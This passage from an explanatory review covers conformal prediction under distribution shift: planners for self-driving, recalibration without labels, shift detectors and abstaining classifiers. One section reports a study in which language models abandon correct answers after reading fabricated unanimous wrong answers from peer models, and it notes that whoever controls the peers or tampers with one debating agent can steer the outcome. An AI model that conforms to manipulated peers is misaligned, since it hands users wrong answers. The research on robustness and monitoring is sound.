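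Rahaman and colleagues compared four planners. One used only the original calibration data, and another used artificial errors without enlarging the threshold. The other two enlarged the threshold using a bound estimated either from test data or from the generative model's own error. Both kept coverage on target and safety nearly perfect in all ten settings. When the car planned its whole route at the start, the original calibration led to frequent safety violations, and artificial errors without a larger threshold led to some. Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even where coverage was poor, because the car could correct its route as the others moved.

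These results support the idea, but the test was an easy one because the settings vary along a single dimension and four of the five unseen settings lie between ones the model had learned from. For conditions without data, the method uses the bound from the nearest known conditions, which is reasonable for slightly denser traffic but much less so for the first snowfall. The safety guarantee holds only if the bound is right and the planner finds a route at every step. Speed may also be a problem. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and planning plus generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors took less than half a second. The simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, so a total near half a second would be too slow for replanning at every step.

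### Using new cases without their outcomes

A hospital with a new scanner collects hundreds of images long before it knows the diagnoses. Correia and Louizos use such unlabelled cases to correct the calibration. The model gives a score to every possible label for an image, so the true label's unknown score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Across all the new images, the distributions of these lowest and highest scores therefore bound the unknown distribution of true-label scores.

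The method uses the bracket to compute an upper bound on the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible targets. It then chooses weights for the calibration cases that minimize this bound. A second version uses a narrower bracket, running from labels drawn according to the model's probabilities to labels drawn at random. This bracket usually contains the true distribution but isn't certain to.

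With 300 labelled calibration images, 300 unlabelled new ones and a 90% target, average coverage on ImageNet-C was as follows, with the average number of labels per set in brackets:

| Calibration | Mild corruption | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 78.7% (2.7) | 58.7% (3.3) | 29.8% (3.3) |
| Estimated density ratio | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 48.2% (29.4) |
| Lowest and highest scores | 92.7% (17.8) | 89.4% (72.2) | 74.7% (151.4) |
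| Narrower bracket | 94.8% (29.4) | 93.5% (123.3) | 84.0% (265.5) |
| Best achievable | 89.8% (10.7) | 89.9% (80.1) | 89.7% (338.6) |

The method recovers most of the lost coverage without new labels, but it doesn't guarantee the target. Under severe corruption, coverage was still 6 to 15 percentage points too low. Correia and Louizos warn that the new weights can be worse than the old calibration when there is little or no shift, and they advise checking for a shift first.

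The last row matters more for decisions. Even with the best possible calibration, a severely corrupted image needs a set of about 339 labels. With a set that large, a max-min rule would nearly always choose the most cautious action.

### Language models that hear from other models

The scores can change even when the features stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four small open language models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then asked the models similar questions after showing them a made-up discussion in which several other models gave their answers.

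When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the peers disagreed or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%. In one run, unanimous wrong answers from peers removed the correct answer from the prediction set for 19.8% of questions and added it for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

Coverage fell more on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su also combined the four models by averaging their probabilities and calibrated the result as one system. Its overall coverage under pressure was 76%, but among the tenth of questions where the correct answer had only just qualified for the set, coverage fell from 87% to 47%.

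Under the act-or-refer rule, the combined system acted on a wrong answer instead of referring the question in 12% of the cases where the peers turned its top answer from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model tested, the figure was 71%, although it had been the most confident model before any peer input. Both percentages count only the questions where the peers caused such a change, typically about 64 per test for the combined system. The models are also well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models.

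Reweighting can't correct for this because the questions are the same as before, so the density ratio is 1 for every question and every calibration example keeps its original weight. Counting the peers' discussion as part of the input would turn the change into a covariate shift, but the ratio would again be infinite because the calibration data contain no such discussions. Hu and Su add that whoever controls the peers can change what the peers write at any time, so there is no fixed new population to reweight towards.

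Raising the threshold so that sets include less probable answers doesn't help much either. The combined system already includes any answer with a probability of at least about 10%, so adding just over 0.1 to its threshold would put all four options in every set. Peer pressure lowered one model's probability for the correct answer by much more than that, 0.75 on average.

Calibrating on questions asked under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the system then acted on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% when it was calibrated and used without peers. Calibrating this way also requires the operator to know in advance what the pressure will look like.

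*From Debate to Decision* describes a conformal deliberation method in which three language models debate for four rounds before the system acts or refers the case. The method computes a new threshold for each round from calibration debates that have reached the same round, so its calibration data already include the models' ordinary influence on one another. Hu and Su slightly overstate their result when they present it as a defeat of this method, because they tested a version calibrated before any discussion. When they calibrated under the same pressure that the system faced in use, the rate of wrong commitments fell from 12% to 2.6%.

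Their study shows what happens if the agents in use behave differently from those in the calibration debates, for example because someone has tampered with one. *From Debate to Decision* states that its guarantee requires exchangeable data and an unchanged debate procedure. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions and for a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover the proposed system, which saves time by stopping at the first round with a one-answer set.

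Even without a shift, the method misses some wrong agreements. Of the 586 cases that ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, it would have referred the 81.9% whose prediction set contained more than one answer. It would also have referred 31.9% of the cases that ended in agreement on the right answer. Simple cut-offs on the highest probability or on the spread of the probabilities detected 79 to 80% of the wrong agreements.

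### Noticing a shift in time

Even if no repair covers every shift, a system might detect a shift and become more cautious. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Each test stream had 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 cases, some or all of which came from a shifted source. The detectors received the inputs and the model's outputs, but not the correct answers.

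When the second half of a stream was fully shifted, the best detectors found new subject areas and requests that fitted none of the options in 97 to 100% of streams, usually within 13 cases. A change in how often each answer was the correct one was much harder to detect, because each input still looked normal. Detectors based on confidence or on unusual inputs almost always missed it. A test that compared the frequencies of the predicted answers with their usual frequencies detected it in 95 to 99% of streams, after about 36 cases. The same test was the best at detecting altered lists of options, but it found only 64 to 70% of these changes, after roughly 90 cases. It raised false alarms in 6 to 10% of unshifted streams, against an intended 5%.

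A delay of 36 cases in detecting a shift may be acceptable when the cases are customer messages. If they are patients, and a third of decisions are wrong after the shift, about 12 patients will have had the wrong treatment by the time it is detected. A car may need to detect the shift within a single case.

No detector of this kind can pick up a change that leaves the inputs and predictions as they were. If a new infection produces the same X-rays as an old one, the hospital can learn that the prediction sets are now wrong only from patients' actual diagnoses. Suppose it expects 90% coverage and raises an alarm when the sets omit the true diagnosis for ten or more of 50 patients. The chance of an alarm is about 2.5% if coverage is still 90%, and 87% if it has dropped to 74%. But the hospital needs 50 confirmed diagnoses first, which may take weeks.

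### Abstaining when the shift is unfamiliar

Saeed and colleagues also built a system that declines to answer when its estimated risk is too high. They certify its cut-off much as Dong and Shinnou do, so that with 90% confidence the error rate among answered cases stays below a target. This guarantee holds for any source of cases for which labelled calibration data are available. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, for which they only count how often the error rate exceeded the target.

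With a 10% target, they ran 27 tests per model, covering nine shifted sources and three training runs:

| Rule for answering | Small model: tests above target | Error rate | Share answered | Larger model: tests above target | Error rate | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-label conformal sets | 14 | 24.5% | 54% | 9 | 12.1% | 74% |
| Certified cut-off on highest probability | 15 | 16.0% | 43% | 5 | 7.7% | 56% |
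| Certified cut-off on a learned risk score | 5 | 6.4% | 38% | 3 | 4.8% | 56% |
| Full system, with shift monitoring | 4 | 5.2% | 33% | 6 | 6.2% | 60% |

The one-label conformal sets did poorly, as expected. Most of the improvement came from the learned risk score, and shift monitoring added little. When the target was 5%, the full system never exceeded it, but only because it abstained on nearly every shifted case.

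Switching to a stricter cut-off after an alarm helped unevenly. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the share of streams that exceeded the target fell from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so that every remaining option was wrong, the full system declined only about 40% of the questions.

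Some safety claims hold under any shift because they don't depend on data. The certificate of 7 for scanning the breathless patient is an example, so a hospital that doubts its calibration can still order scans and rely on that certificate. The certificate does assume that the utilities are right and that the new patients don't have a condition missing from the list. A car in traffic may have no action with such a certificate.

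Restoring a statistical guarantee requires outcomes from the new setting. After retraining their models, Saeed and colleagues certified new cut-offs with 160 labelled cases from each source. For customer requests, the small model could then answer 45% of cases with an error rate of 4.5%. For financial news, it answered about five of 400 cases and got two wrong. On its original tasks, its error rate was 11.6%, above the 10% limit that the new certificate was supposed to ensure.
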